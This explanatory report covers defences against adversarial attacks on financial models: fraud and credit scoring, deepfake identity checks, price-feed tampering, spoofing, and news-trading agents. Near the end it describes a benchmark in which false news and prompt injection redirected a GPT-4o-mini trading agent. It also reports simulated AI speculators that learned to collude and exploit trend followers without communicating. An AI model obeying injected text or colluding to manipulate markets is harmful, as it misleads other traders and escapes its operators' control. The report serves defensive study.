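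The researchers let the attacker change the raw payment but not directly change the features the bank computed from it. If spending on a card over the past hour was $1,200 and the thief cut a $100 payment within that total to $50, the total had to become $1,150. Setting the total directly might produce a history no card could have. After each round of attacks, the researchers retrained the LightGBM model on the altered frauds and attacked the new version.

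Moderate attacks reduced the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but reduced performance on ordinary payments by 4% to 7%. Before the defence, the model caught 58% of fraud while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate payments. With the defence, the bank must either miss more fraud at that false-positive rate or block more legitimate payments to catch as much fraud as before.

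Newer evidence from computer security is mixed. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) retrained tree ensembles after adding attacked records equal to a quarter of the training set. In one test, accuracy on ordinary records fell by only 0.1 percentage points. But in a harder test, the retrained model was 32% accurate under medium-sized alterations and 7% accurate under the largest.

### How vulnerable are trees to begin with?

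Recent studies appear to disagree completely. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked models of Lending Club data while keeping the altered applications consistent with nine rules. The table gives the percentage of cases in the attacked class that each model classified correctly. For the last column, they designed the attack on a different neural network, VIME, and reused the altered records.

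| Model | No attack | Direct attack | Attack designed on VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 |
| STG (neural network that selects its features) | 66.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 |

The two foundation models were trained on many synthetic tables and can make predictions for a new task after reading example rows, without further training. This ability did not make them safer. Replacing some of the example rows with attacked ones raised the score of one of the models from 9.9% to 41.2%, still well below the 81.5% achieved by an adversarially trained STG.

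Yet *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found tree ensembles very robust at detecting network intrusions. Even at the larger of two limits on alterations, XGBoost provably detected at least 99.3% of attacks and a random forest at least 98.8%. The experiments used different data and scales, so the limits aren't directly comparable. An important difference is that the intruders could not change some of the features.

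FraudBench shows, for a neural network, how much it can matter which features an attacker can change. On one set of online payments, an average of 93.7 valid disguises succeeded when the attacker could change any feature, but only 4.3 when the attacker could change only those a fraudster might control. On Lending Club, the same kind of restriction did not protect the model, because borrowers control some of the features it relies on most. So a bank can't tell whether its model is safe just from knowing that it uses XGBoost. It has to find out how much of the model's accuracy comes from features that its customers can change.

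### Certified guarantees

Certification proves that no alteration within a stated limit would change the decision, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found no such alteration. For a tree ensemble, a solver can check whether any permitted combination of values would take the score below the blocking threshold. If the solver proves that none would, the record is certified. The intrusion study obtained its figures this way.

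The number of combinations to check can grow explosively with the size of the ensemble. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) says that certified methods often scale poorly to tables with many kinds of features, which limits their use in finance. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) avoid part of this problem by training trees that are easier to check.

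Their method keeps the trees' thresholds apart. If an attacker can change an amount by up to $50, two trees may not split payments at amounts within $100 of each other. One tree could split at $500 and another at $700, for example, because no payment is within $50 of both thresholds. The checker can then work out the most an attacker could lower each tree's contribution and add up the results. Suppose three trees contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to a fraud score, and the bank blocks anything above 0.8. If no permitted alteration can lower any contribution by more than 0.1, the score can't fall below 0.9, and the payment stays blocked.

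This addition works when the attacker can change every feature by up to the same limit. A money budget is harder to handle because the attacker has to choose which changes to spend it on, and checking every possible choice can again take too long. Calzavara and colleagues have a slower algorithm for such limits and report that it performs very well in practice. Making ensembles easier to check sacrifices some predictive power, although *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), which introduced the idea for simpler ensembles, found the loss limited.

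A certificate is most useful for a high-value decision that depends on a few changeable numbers. It doesn't cover alterations beyond its stated limit, and a thief who buys a different stolen card may change a dozen features at once. It also doesn't protect honest customers from being wrongly refused, because a model can be provably consistent and still make the wrong decision.

### Ensembles, secrecy and query limits

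In FraudBench, combining different models mostly did not make them safer from attack. Zeng and colleagues averaged the fraud scores of XGBoost, a logistic regression and a neural network. On Lending Club data, an attack using only model scores flipped 290 of XGBoost's decisions, 2,797 of the neural network's and 2,836 of the combined model's. Averaging in the weaker models made the combined model more vulnerable than XGBoost alone. The combined model did have the best average result on the European card data, so a bank should test its own combined model against attacks before assuming it is more or less secure.

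Returning only "approved" or "declined" instead of a score slows an attacker down but does not remove the danger. An attack that used only these decisions reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC on the European card data to 0.002, about what random ranking would give, although those anonymised records may not match any real purchases. Attackers may not even need to query the model. In the table above, records designed to fool VIME reduced XGBoost to 10.2% without any queries to XGBoost, about as much damage as attacking it directly. But VIME was trained on the same dataset as XGBoost, and attacks using some other substitute models worked much less well.

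Limits on repeated attempts are still worth having because they cost little and many attackers' searches need thousands of answers from the model. The bank should count attempts by something that is hard to replace. A limit per card does little to stop a fraudster with hundreds of stolen cards, so the bank also needs to count by device, merchant and delivery address. Honest people will sometimes hit these limits, especially if they mistype a number or share a connection with many others, and they need a quick way to prove who they are.

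US law also limits how much lenders can keep secret, because they must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Without those reasons, an honest applicant can't correct a mistake or work on the problem.

### Features that are expensive to fake

Replacing the signals that attackers can easily change may protect a detection system more than replacing its model. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, scored changes to phishing websites by the time they take, with one point for a change that an attacker could make within a day and four for several weeks of work. The four models they tested, from logistic regression to XGBoost, performed very well on ordinary data. But the median score needed to evade each model was two points, and more than 80% of the changes in the lowest-scoring evasions involved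 the same few surface features.

If a single change costing one unit can disguise half of the frauds that a model catches, the median cost of evasion can't be more than one unit, however sophisticated the model is. The defender has to make that change more expensive or stop the model from depending on it. Removing only some of the features that are cheap to change may not be enough. When Allagan and colleagues kept mainly expensive features but left in one cheap one, a site's security certificate, the median cost stayed at two units.

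In a payment model, a device type that costs 10 cents to fake should carry less weight than a two-year history of ordinary purchases with the same merchant. In a credit model, income confirmed by an employer or a bank feed is much harder to invent than income typed into a form. A bank can sometimes keep a feature that is cheap to fake by verifying it, which makes it more expensive to fake.

Signals that are hard to fake tend to be ones that people build up over time, so honest applicants without a long history can lose out. Niewzwaag and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve figure that about 11% of US adults have no credit record or too little of one to score, with Black and Hispanic communities disproportionately affected. A model that trusts only long histories would be hard to manipulate, but it would also shut out many of these people. Accepting verified rent payments or bank transactions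 gives them another way to show that they can repay.

### Linked accounts and fraud rings

Some fraud is hard to see in any single record. Suppose ten new accounts each receive $900 and send it to the same payee within an hour. Each transfer may look ordinary even though the overall pattern is unusual. Banks can look for such patterns by building a graph that links accounts, devices, addresses and payees through payments or shared details. A graph neural network is a model that scores each item in the graph using information from the items linked to it.

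This makes the attacker's job harder, because a fake account now needs convincing connections, but fraud rings can manufacture those too. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated groups that add new points and links so that several of their members look honest at once. Their attack outperformed earlier ones on graphs of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. None of these was a payment network, so how well it would work against a bank is uncertain. Still, a test that disguises one account at a time would miss this kind of attack.

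Links between accounts, like features, are more useful when they are harder to manipulate. A fraud ring can easily give every account its own email address and phone number. It is harder to avoid moving the money to somewhere its members can withdraw it, so flows of money deserve more weight than shared contact details. Delaying the first large withdrawal from a new account would also give the bank more time to see the rest of the pattern.

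Sharing a device, address or payment agent with a known fraudster is a poor reason to refuse someone outright. Families use the same tablet, students live at the same address, and recent migrants may all send money through one agent. A bank that blocks accounts because of such a link alone will punish people for what others did. It would be fairer to use the link to trigger a review, and to require some evidence from the person's own transactions before closing the account.

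### Gaming a credit score and improving it

A stolen-card payment remains fraudulent however well the thief disguises it, but a credit applicant who changes a model input may really have become a better risk. For example, paying off a card balance can lower both the estimated and the actual chance of default. Paying to join a stranger's well-kept credit account, however, can raise the score without making the borrower more able to repay. This practice is called piggybacking.

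Kireev and colleagues include piggybacking in their loan experiment. They assume that each purchase costs an illustrative $10,000 and closes half the gap between the applicant's score and a perfect 1. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one purchase, and reaching 0.9375 takes three, or $30,000. High scores are therefore expensive to fake under these assumptions, but a lender can't use the calculation to determine whether a particular applicant bought the score or earned it.

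Adversarial training doesn't distinguish false changes to a record from real ones. It gives the altered record its original label, so an applicant who would have defaulted on an income of $30,000 is still labeled a defaulter at $40,000. That label is right if the extra income is invented but may be wrong if the applicant has a better job. A model trained this way learns to give less weight to income in both cases, so honest applicants benefit less from real increases in income.

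Researchers in strategic classification study how applicants respond to a lender's rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the lender chooses a rule, and each applicant then changes their features if approval is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. A lender that expects this can adjust its rule in advance. Suppose it would normally approve scores of 600 or above, but applicants can easily add 40 points. Raising the threshold to 640 offsets the gaming, but a reliable borrower with an honest score of 620 must then game the rule too or lose the loan.

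*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines social burden as the money or effort that qualified applicants must spend to be accepted. It shows that a lender increases this burden when it makes its decisions more accurate by anticipating gaming. Groups that find it harder to raise their scores can suffer most, even when their members are just as likely to repay. Lenders should therefore measure how many good borrowers each stricter rule would refuse, with separate counts for people with short credit histories and for legally protected groups.

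A lender can reward improvement without rewarding gaming only if it knows which features cause repayment and which merely accompany it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that designing such incentives is at least as hard as working out cause and effect. Past loan data alone often won't reveal which features cause repayment, because people who pay off debts just before applying may differ in many other ways from those who don't. The lender could learn more by offering a random group of borrowers help to reduce their debts and checking whether they default less often than borrowers who weren't offered it.

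Until it has such evidence, a lender can verify the features that are easiest to invent and check whether sudden changes last. A borrower who keeps a card balance low for six months gives the lender more information than one whose balance drops for a week and then returns to its old level. But someone who needs a loan to replace a broken car may not be able to wait six months.

### Fake faces and fake video

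When a bank opens an account online, it often asks the customer to photograph an identity document and record a short video of their face. Software compares the two faces and tries to confirm that a live person is present. In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues classify deepfakes mainly by how the attacker makes them, but how the fake reaches the software matters just as much when choosing a defence.

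In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows a fake face to a real camera, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a face on another screen. The camera records what is in front of it, so the software can look for physical traces such as the flatness of paper, the fine pattern of a screen, or skin that fails to reflect a coloured flash as expected.

In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds fake video into the software as though it had come from the camera, so there may be no paper or screen to detect. The main defence is to verify where the video came from. The bank's app can check that it is running unaltered on a genuine phone, that the video comes from the phone's physical camera, and that nobody replaced the video on the way to the bank. Asking the person to turn their head or follow a random sequence of colours helps against old recordings, but software that alters a face live may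 be able to respond to these prompts.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test the detection of presentation attacks, while the European specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, deals with injection attacks. A good result under ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore doesn't show that a supplier's product can stop injection attacks.

Every test of either kind should give two error rates: the share of attacks that the system accepts and the share of genuine people it rejects. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 applicants use fake faces, and a detector misses 5% of the fakes and rejects 2% of genuine applicants. It would stop 950 fakes and turn away 1,980 genuine applicants, so about two-thirds of those rejected would be genuine. Making the detector stricter would catch more fakes but also reject more genuine applicants.

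Deepfake detectors can also do much worse on fakes in circulation than on test benchmarks. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with earlier benchmarks, their AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A video detector that had scored near 1 would therefore do little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but did not match human forensic analysts.

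These figures don't measure the error rates of identity checks, which can control how the customer records the video and can examine the phone as well as the picture. They also predate the current generation of video software. A bank needs error rates for its own product, tested on recent fakes made with tools that the supplier did not use in training, with separate results for presentation and injection attacks. It should also compare how often the system rejects genuine people across skin tones, ages and phone prices, because an average can hide a group that the system regularly rejects.

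The bank can also rely less on the face check. Many passports contain a chip with a digitally signed photograph, which a phone can read and a fraudster can't alter without breaking the signature. The signature doesn't protect the live video that the bank compares with the photograph. A low transfer limit on new accounts reduces what an attacker can gain from a successful fake, and so how much they would spend on making one. Customers who have no chip passport or suitable phone, or whom the face check wrongly rejects, need another route, such as a branch visit or a call with trained staff. That route has to be at least as hard to fool as the automated check, or fraudsters will use it.

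## Defending trading models that read prices and orders

A trading model mostly reads prices and orders that come from strangers, and it can't ask them for better evidence as a bank can ask a loan applicant. An attacker can alter the data feed so that the model reads prices that never occurred, or place real but misleading orders, which the exchange then accurately reports to everyone. Verifying that the data is authentic can stop the first attack but not the second, because the misleading orders are real. The defender then has to make the model rely less on orders or depend on the exchange to catch the trader.

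### Altering the price feed

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) tested the first kind of attack on three small neural networks. Each network read 25 minutes of prices and volumes for a large US company and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. On data from 2017 and 2018, the networks were right about two-thirds of the time. The attacker controlled the data feed, either because they intercepted it between the broker and the trading program or because the broker was dishonest or hacked.

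Attackers can't calculate changes for prices that don't exist yet, so the researchers used three days of old data to calculate one pattern of small changes and added it to prices from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or less than four cents on a $141 share. With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time, compared with a baseline of roughly 50%, since the test data contained equal numbers of rises and falls. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

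A pattern designed for one network also worked on the other two 93% to 95% of the time, so averaging the three networks' predictions would probably not have helped. All three used the same code to turn prices into features, and Nehemya and colleagues think this is why the networks shared the weakness.

The researchers then tested two defences under conditions that unrealistically favoured the defender, who knew the attacker's pattern and what share of the inputs carried it. The attacker also did not adapt. Even so, a nearest-neighbour detector, which judges each input by the known examples most similar to it, failed to find the altered data. A neural detector found more of it but raised too many false alarms to be reliable. Both detectors got worse over the weeks, so a firm would have to keep replacing them.

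The other defence was adversarial training. When attacked examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on unaltered prices also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. Since guessing would score about 50% on both measures, retraining removed roughly half of both the attack's effect and the model's advantage over guessing.

Both defences struggled because prices are noisy. A share price that is 0.02% too high is still plausible. To recognise it as false, a detector would need a good estimate of the correct price, which is nearly the same problem as forecasting it. Retraining probably fails because the model's small advantage comes from slight price movements, which retraining teaches it to ignore. A credit model has stronger evidence to use, which may be why adversarial training lowered the performance of Niewzwaag and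 colleagues' transformer by less than one percentage point.

### Later tests of detection and retraining

Newer work supports the finding about detectors but has not settled the one about retraining. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacked N-HiTS, a more modern forecasting network, after training it on ten years of daily prices for 360 large US companies. Changing each price by at most 2% doubled the slope of the forecast. Detectors trained on two versions of the attack were right 52% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector reached 93% on price histories produced by a generative network, which were easy to recognise because they all had much the same shape.

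Luszczynski did not try adversarial training, which he considered infeasible for a model that learns from overlapping windows of prices, although he said someone should test it. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) found that small, calculated changes also mislead large pretrained forecasting models, and left defences to future work. The 2021 result therefore remains the most direct evidence on retraining, though it comes from three small networks, one attack and a few months of data. A firm with a newer model should run its own test and measure both the attacks it stops and the trading profit it loses on unmanipulated data.

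### Checking where prices came from

If altered prices look normal, a firm has more to gain from checking where they came from. Nehemya and colleagues suggest buying data from several brokers and discarding whatever doesn't match. They acknowledge that this is expensive for a small trader, and that unaltered feeds also differ because of technical errors and timing. For example, two brokers might end the same minute at slightly different moments and report closing prices a cent or two apart. On the cheaper shares in the 2021 test, the attack changed prices by only 3.6 cents on average, so a tolerance wide enough to accept ordinary differences could let much of the attack through.

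Comparing individual trades avoids this problem. Exchanges commonly number their messages, and two unaltered copies of the same trade should show exactly the same price and size. The firm can then calculate its own one-minute summaries from the trades that match. It should compare every trade it uses, because a single false price can do a lot of damage. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that changing one of 30 daily Google prices by about $10 hurt simulated profits about half as much as changing all 30 by about $4.50.

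Agreement between two price feeds helps confirm a price only if the feeds are independent. Two brokers who buy their data from the same supplier will both pass on any false price it sends. Before paying for a second feed, the firm should ask both providers where they get their data.

Comparing the two feeds doesn't have to delay trading. A fast trader could act on the first feed, check it against the second a moment later and stop if they disagree. The trader might lose money on a few trades, but the attack in the 2021 test altered 25 minutes of data, so even a check that took a minute would catch it early. A trader who holds shares for days can wait for both feeds.

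A firm should also keep each price as it first arrived. Nehemya and colleagues tested separate 25-minute windows rather than a continuous stream. In a stream that updates every minute, each price belongs to 25 successive windows, and the attacker's pattern would change it differently in each one. If the attacker sent a new version of the history every minute, it would contradict prices the firm had already stored. Exchanges do cancel and correct some trades, but they announce these changes, so the firm can check whether a revision is legitimate.

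Digital signatures offer stronger protection. A signature lets the recipient verify who produced a message and that nobody has changed it since. If the exchange signs its trade reports, a hacked or dishonest broker can't alter them without invalidating the signature. If only the broker signs, or the firm relies on an encrypted connection to the broker, the data is protected from tampering in transit but not from tampering by the broker. Signing and verifying add delay, which high-speed traders will be reluctant to accept. An exchange could reduce the delay by signing messages in batches, and traders could verify messages just after acting on them.

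A signature can't show that a message is late or missing, but sequence numbers reveal gaps, and timestamps reveal data that someone has delayed or replayed. But timing checks would do little against the 2021 attack, because adding a ready-made pattern to a price takes almost no time. Nehemya and colleagues did not test any of these checks, including the comparison of brokers that they proposed, so the argument for them is based on how they work rather than on measured results.

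Luszczynski describes malware that changes prices inside the forecasting software, after they have passed every check on the feed. Comparing a hash, a short fingerprint of the software's files, with the one the developer published would expose tampering by an outsider. But a dishonest developer could publish the hash of the altered version, so the firm also needs a second person to review the code.

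### Misleading a model with real orders

The second attacker doesn't have to alter the data feed. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) used recorded order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares from autumn 2019. The models read one minute of the order book and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. This is hard to predict, and the models were right only 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

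The researchers calculated which extra orders would mislead each model. For one neural network trading Ford stock, the orders reduced accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. They amounted to 0.4% of the shares in the order book, and an attacker would have needed about $24,000 to place them. Random orders worth over $2 million reduced accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. The attacker's average cost was less than $1, excluding fees, because other traders rarely traded with the orders.

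That attack is unrealistic because it requires knowing both the model and the next minute of trading. The researchers therefore also used a substitute model to calculate a fixed sequence of orders in advance. For Ford stock, sequences amounting to about 1% of the order book misled the models in 10% to 40% of cases. These percentages cover only cases where the model would otherwise have been right and the right answer wasn't the one the attacker wanted.

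The Nvidia model was much harder to attack, and its accuracy fell by no more than about eight points. One Nvidia share cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, so even the smallest order changed the model's input by a large step. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that models of expensive, less heavily traded shares may generally be more robust, at least if they use the same kind of input. A firm can use this when deciding which of its markets to test first.

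An attacker can mislead a trading model without making money from it. Goldblum and colleagues measured wrong predictions in replays of recorded trading, where nobody else could react to the attacker. In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) simulated a market whose traders did react. The attacker reduced a market maker's average profit to 67% of its normal level but lost money itself. Random orders reduced the profit almost as much, to 71%.

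Miot's market maker was easy to disturb because it moved its prices by a fixed amount whenever buy and sell orders were out of balance, however small the difference. Timber Hill's program had a similar flaw, moving its prices after every trade, whatever the trade's size. If the programs had moved their prices in proportion to the size of the imbalance or trade, small orders would have been much less effective.

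### Relying less on orders that can disappear

An unfilled order is weak evidence of demand because the trader can cancel it. In the simulated markets of *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), spoofing harmed the traders that read the order book, and the harm grew with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. A defender can reduce this harm by choosing inputs that are more expensive to fake.

Goldblum and colleagues' models show what to avoid. They read the average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, with each price weighted by the number of shares on offer there. If the book holds S shares at an average price A, adding s shares at price p moves the average by

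s(p − A) / (S + s)

Suppose the average is $9.00. An order to buy at $8.91 moves it nine times as far as an equally large order at $8.99, even though the order at $8.91 is much less likely to result in a trade. So this input responds most to the orders that an attacker can place most safely. That fits with the calculated attacks, whose orders were mostly at the edges of the book. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research that found spoofers' orders deep in the book too.

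A trading model's input is safer if it gives more weight to orders near the best price, orders that have been in the market for some time and completed trades. An attacker then has to risk having the misleading orders filled. For example, if misleading orders to sell 10,000 shares have a 30% chance of being filled at a loss of two cents a share, the expected cost is $60, compared with less than $1 in the 2021 experiment. Completed trades can also mislead a model, as Timber Hill discovered, but the attacker has to put money into them.

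Giving less weight to the order book also discards real information, and the amount varies by share. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an imbalance between buy and sell orders predicted the next second's price change on one day in June 2012. For Apple, Amazon and Google, moving from a balanced book to one with only buy orders predicted a rise of at most 3% of the half-spread, which is half the gap between the best buying and selling prices. For Intel and Microsoft, the figures were 35% and 48%. A model trading the first three shares could have ignored the imbalance without losing much information, but one trading Intel or Microsoft would have lost a useful signal.

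These figures are old and cover a single day, so a firm should repeat the measurement on the markets it trades. It can train its model with and without the order-book inputs and compare the profits. If the difference is small, removing the inputs is the simplest defence. Otherwise, the firm can keep them but limit how far they alone can change a decision.

Traders on public exchanges usually can't discount orders according to who placed them, because the order book is anonymous. The exchange can see which accounts regularly cancel large orders, but traders can't. Even if they could, a high cancellation rate would be weak evidence of manipulation, because honest market makers cancel most of their orders as prices change.

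### Changing what the market shows

Exchanges can also make spoofing less effective by showing less of the order book. Xintong Wang, Michael Wellman and colleagues studied this in simulations between 2017 and 2021. Some of their simulated traders ignored the order book and others learned from it. The learners made prices more accurate and increased the traders' total gains, but spoofers could mislead the learners, which distorted prices and reduced those gains. If everyone stopped reading the order book, spoofing would fail, but the market would also lose the benefits of learning from it.

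In 2018 Wang, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Wellman proposed hiding an equal number of the best price levels on each side of the book. A spoofer typically places a large order just behind the best price, where other traders will see it but trade with the orders in front first. If those levels are hidden, other traders can't see the false order. The spoofer also can't see the best price, so might trade by accident.

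Hiding part of the order book also deprives honest traders of information, so it helped overall in only some of the simulated markets. The researchers also simulated spoofers who placed small orders to discover the hidden prices, and found that the effort and risk outweighed the gains. These results depend on how the simulated traders learn, and an exchange would need to test hiding orders on a few securities before adopting it widely.

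A trading firm can get part of the benefit without waiting for the exchange to act. In 2020, Wang, Christopher Hoang and Wellman let simulated traders ignore orders at the price levels where spoofing was most likely. This made the traders harder to mislead, and they remained about as competitive in markets without spoofing. A second change corrected the traders' own prices for errors in what they had learned, and it improved their results with or without spoofing.

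Exchanges can also discourage traders from cancelling orders. EU rules allow exchanges to charge more for orders that traders later cancel, and an exchange could also require orders to stay in the book for a minimum time. Both measures penalise spoofers, but they also penalise market makers who cancel orders for good reasons. Market makers might respond by offering everyone worse prices.

### How exchanges and regulators detect spoofing

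Exchanges know which account placed each order, so they can look for patterns that no single trader can see. A typical warning sign of spoofing is an account that places a large order on one side of the market, trades on the other side and then cancels the large order. Software flags such sequences, and investigators decide whether the trader intended to cancel all along. EU law requires exchanges and brokers to report suspicious orders to regulators. Spoofing is illegal in the United States, where a shared database called the Consolidated Audit Trail helps regulators follow share and option orders across exchanges.

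Nobody knows how much spoofing this catches, because unnoticed cases can't be counted. Some spoofing has gone on for years. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million after US authorities found that its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in metals and Treasury futures over about eight years. Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample for testing a detector, because they include only spoofing that somebody noticed.

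Simulations can at least show how a detector fails. In TradeGauntlet, Nandi and colleagues wrote rules for spotting spoofing and then used two search programs to look for ways around them. Splitting a large order into a schedule of smaller ones could evade the rules. A learned detector caught all 2,400 evasive sessions they tested, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. An exchange that checked 1,000 such sessions a day would have about 150 false alarms to investigate.

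Detectors can also perform differently from one market to another. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) easily found anomalies in one cryptocurrency market but hardly any in bitcoin, which was more volatile. Without knowing how much spoofing each market contained, nobody can tell whether bitcoin traders spoofed less or volatility made their spoofing harder to detect. Missing spoofing in volatile markets would be worrying, because an earlier study cited in the work on spoofability found that spoofing was more likely in busy periods.

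Wang and Wellman addressed evasion in 2020 by training two models against each other. One altered a spoofer's orders to resemble a market maker's, and the other was trained to distinguish the altered orders from the market maker's. They used a simulator to check how the altered orders affected the market, because a disguise is useless to a spoofer if the orders no longer move prices. The disguised orders looked quite different from the original strategy, so they could help train a detector to recognise methods investigators haven't seen yet. But the experiment imitated only one kind of honest trader, and a detector trained this way could still miss other disguises.

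Brokers can block some orders before they reach the exchange, and this works better if they check each customer's orders together. A check that rejects one order for 60 lots may accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price, while a cap on the customer's total unfilled orders would stop both. In Nandi and colleagues' simulations, such caps reduced the gains from moving prices, but by less when prices responded only to orders near the best price.

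These controls also affect honest trading. Nandi and colleagues had two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, trade with legitimate goals in 1,680 simulated sessions. Neither model's orders matched the spoofing patterns. The only alerts came from agents accidentally trading with themselves, which the checks then prevented. But the checks also reduced Sonnet's trading volume as a market maker by about 15%, mostly because they limited how many prices it could quote at once. A broker should therefore measure how much each check restricts legitimate customers, and loosen those that block many honest orders but little else.

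### AI speculators that exploit trend followers

Some manipulation involves no false data and no orders that the trader intends to cancel. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, studied speculators that profit from trend followers, who buy when a price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. According to Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), the speculators were reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn which trades are profitable by trying them. They also had a planning component that accounted for how today's trades would affect tomorrow's market.

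Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. The speculators buy heavily, and the rising price leads trend followers to buy too, until the price reaches $106. The speculators then sell to the trend followers, and the price falls back to $102. A trend follower who bought at $105 has lost $3 a share, although every trade was real and the news was true.

This works only if the speculators act together, which is difficult for two reasons. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains that once the price is far above the asset's true value, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. And if the price never gets that far, the others can do little to punish a speculator who stops cooperating. In the simulations, the algorithms nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating. They used rules triggered by the price, so an unexpected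 price movement could change how they all traded. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created and exploited bubbles, making the market more fragile.

The simulation is evidence that such algorithms can learn to coordinate, but not of how often they do so in real markets. Goldstein argues that experiments with algorithms carry over to the real world more easily than experiments with people, because algorithms, unlike people, aren't aware of being in a laboratory. The algorithms may well be the same, but real speculators face competitors, costs and changing conditions that the simulation may leave out, and any of these could make coordination harder to learn.

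A trend-following model has to react less predictably or less strongly to past prices, because neither a verified feed nor a spoofing detector would help its owner. It could, for example, stop increasing its purchases once a price has risen by a certain amount, unless something other than the price supports buying more. This would cost the firm some profit in genuine long rises. The firm can estimate the protection and the lost profit by running the model in a simulated market, first with ordinary traders and then with speculators that learn to exploit it. It would still need a limit on the total position, enforced outside the model, to guard against whatever the simulation missed.

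Firms that use LLM agents should run the same test, because these agents may follow trends without being told to. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that LLM agents in a simulated auction expected recent price movements to continue. A firm can easily check whether its own agent does this by showing it the same company information with different recent prices and seeing how much its orders change.

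A firm also has to watch its own learning algorithms, which might discover the speculators' strategy on their own. Training that rewards only profit does nothing to discourage it. Reviewers should look for cases where an algorithm builds up a position, attracts other buyers by doing so, and then sells to them, especially if its purchases weren't based on any assessment of the company. Alerts based on sudden price swings may miss this. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained manipulators, herd followers and rational traders for simulated markets, and found that the manipulators caused the fewest periods of stress, but that those periods lasted the longest. Zheng argues for rules tailored to each kind of behaviour instead of uniform limits on volatility or turnover.

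The law may offer the victims little help. Goldstein points out that regulators traditionally look for communication or intent before acting against collusion, but these algorithms can collude without either. He suggests the rules may have to change for markets where algorithms trade with each other. Regulators are also starting to run their own simulations. The Bank for International Settlements has launched a project with European central banks to study how AI agents behave in markets, according to an opinion article in Advisor Perspectives (2026). The article also calls for firms to tell regulators their agents' objectives and trading limits and how the agents were tested. With that information, a regulator could put several firms' agents in the same simulated market and look for coordination that no firm would find by testing only its own agent.

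## Defending agents that trade on news

A secure data feed can't protect an agent that trades on news, because a message can arrive unaltered from a real account and still be false. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) is the most detailed measurement so far of how false news affects such agents, and it also tests several defences a firm might try first.

### False news compared with prompt injection

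The benchmark covers about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks. The main agent used GPT-4o-mini to choose each trade in one step from market data and a news feed. The attacker could only post text in public. An attack succeeded if it changed the agent's choice to buy, sell or hold, or changed the number of shares.

In the main test, the false items were of five types: invented events, claims about investors' mood, one-sided selections of evidence, made-up technical indicators, and claims that several sources agreed. Overall, they changed 62% of decisions. Invented events changed the most, at 79%, and claims about mood the fewest, at 51%. Commands to abandon the agent's instructions, known as prompt injection, changed only 14%.

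The agent's instructions, which were to follow price trends and use the news, explain much of this gap. An injected order to do something else conflicted with those instructions, while a false report was the kind of input the agent was supposed to use. But the 14% figure is a poor guide to prompt injection in general, because the agent had no tools (functions for acting on other systems). A quarter of the injected instructions tried to misuse tools, so they could not work as intended. Without those, the rate was 16%, but neither figure shows what would happen to an agent that can withdraw money.

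### Why content filters miss false news

Defences against prompt injection detect text that acts like an instruction, or train the model not to follow instructions it finds in data. Some also check whether the agent is still doing its assigned task. None of these defences stops false news, because it contains no instruction and an agent that trades on it is still doing its task.

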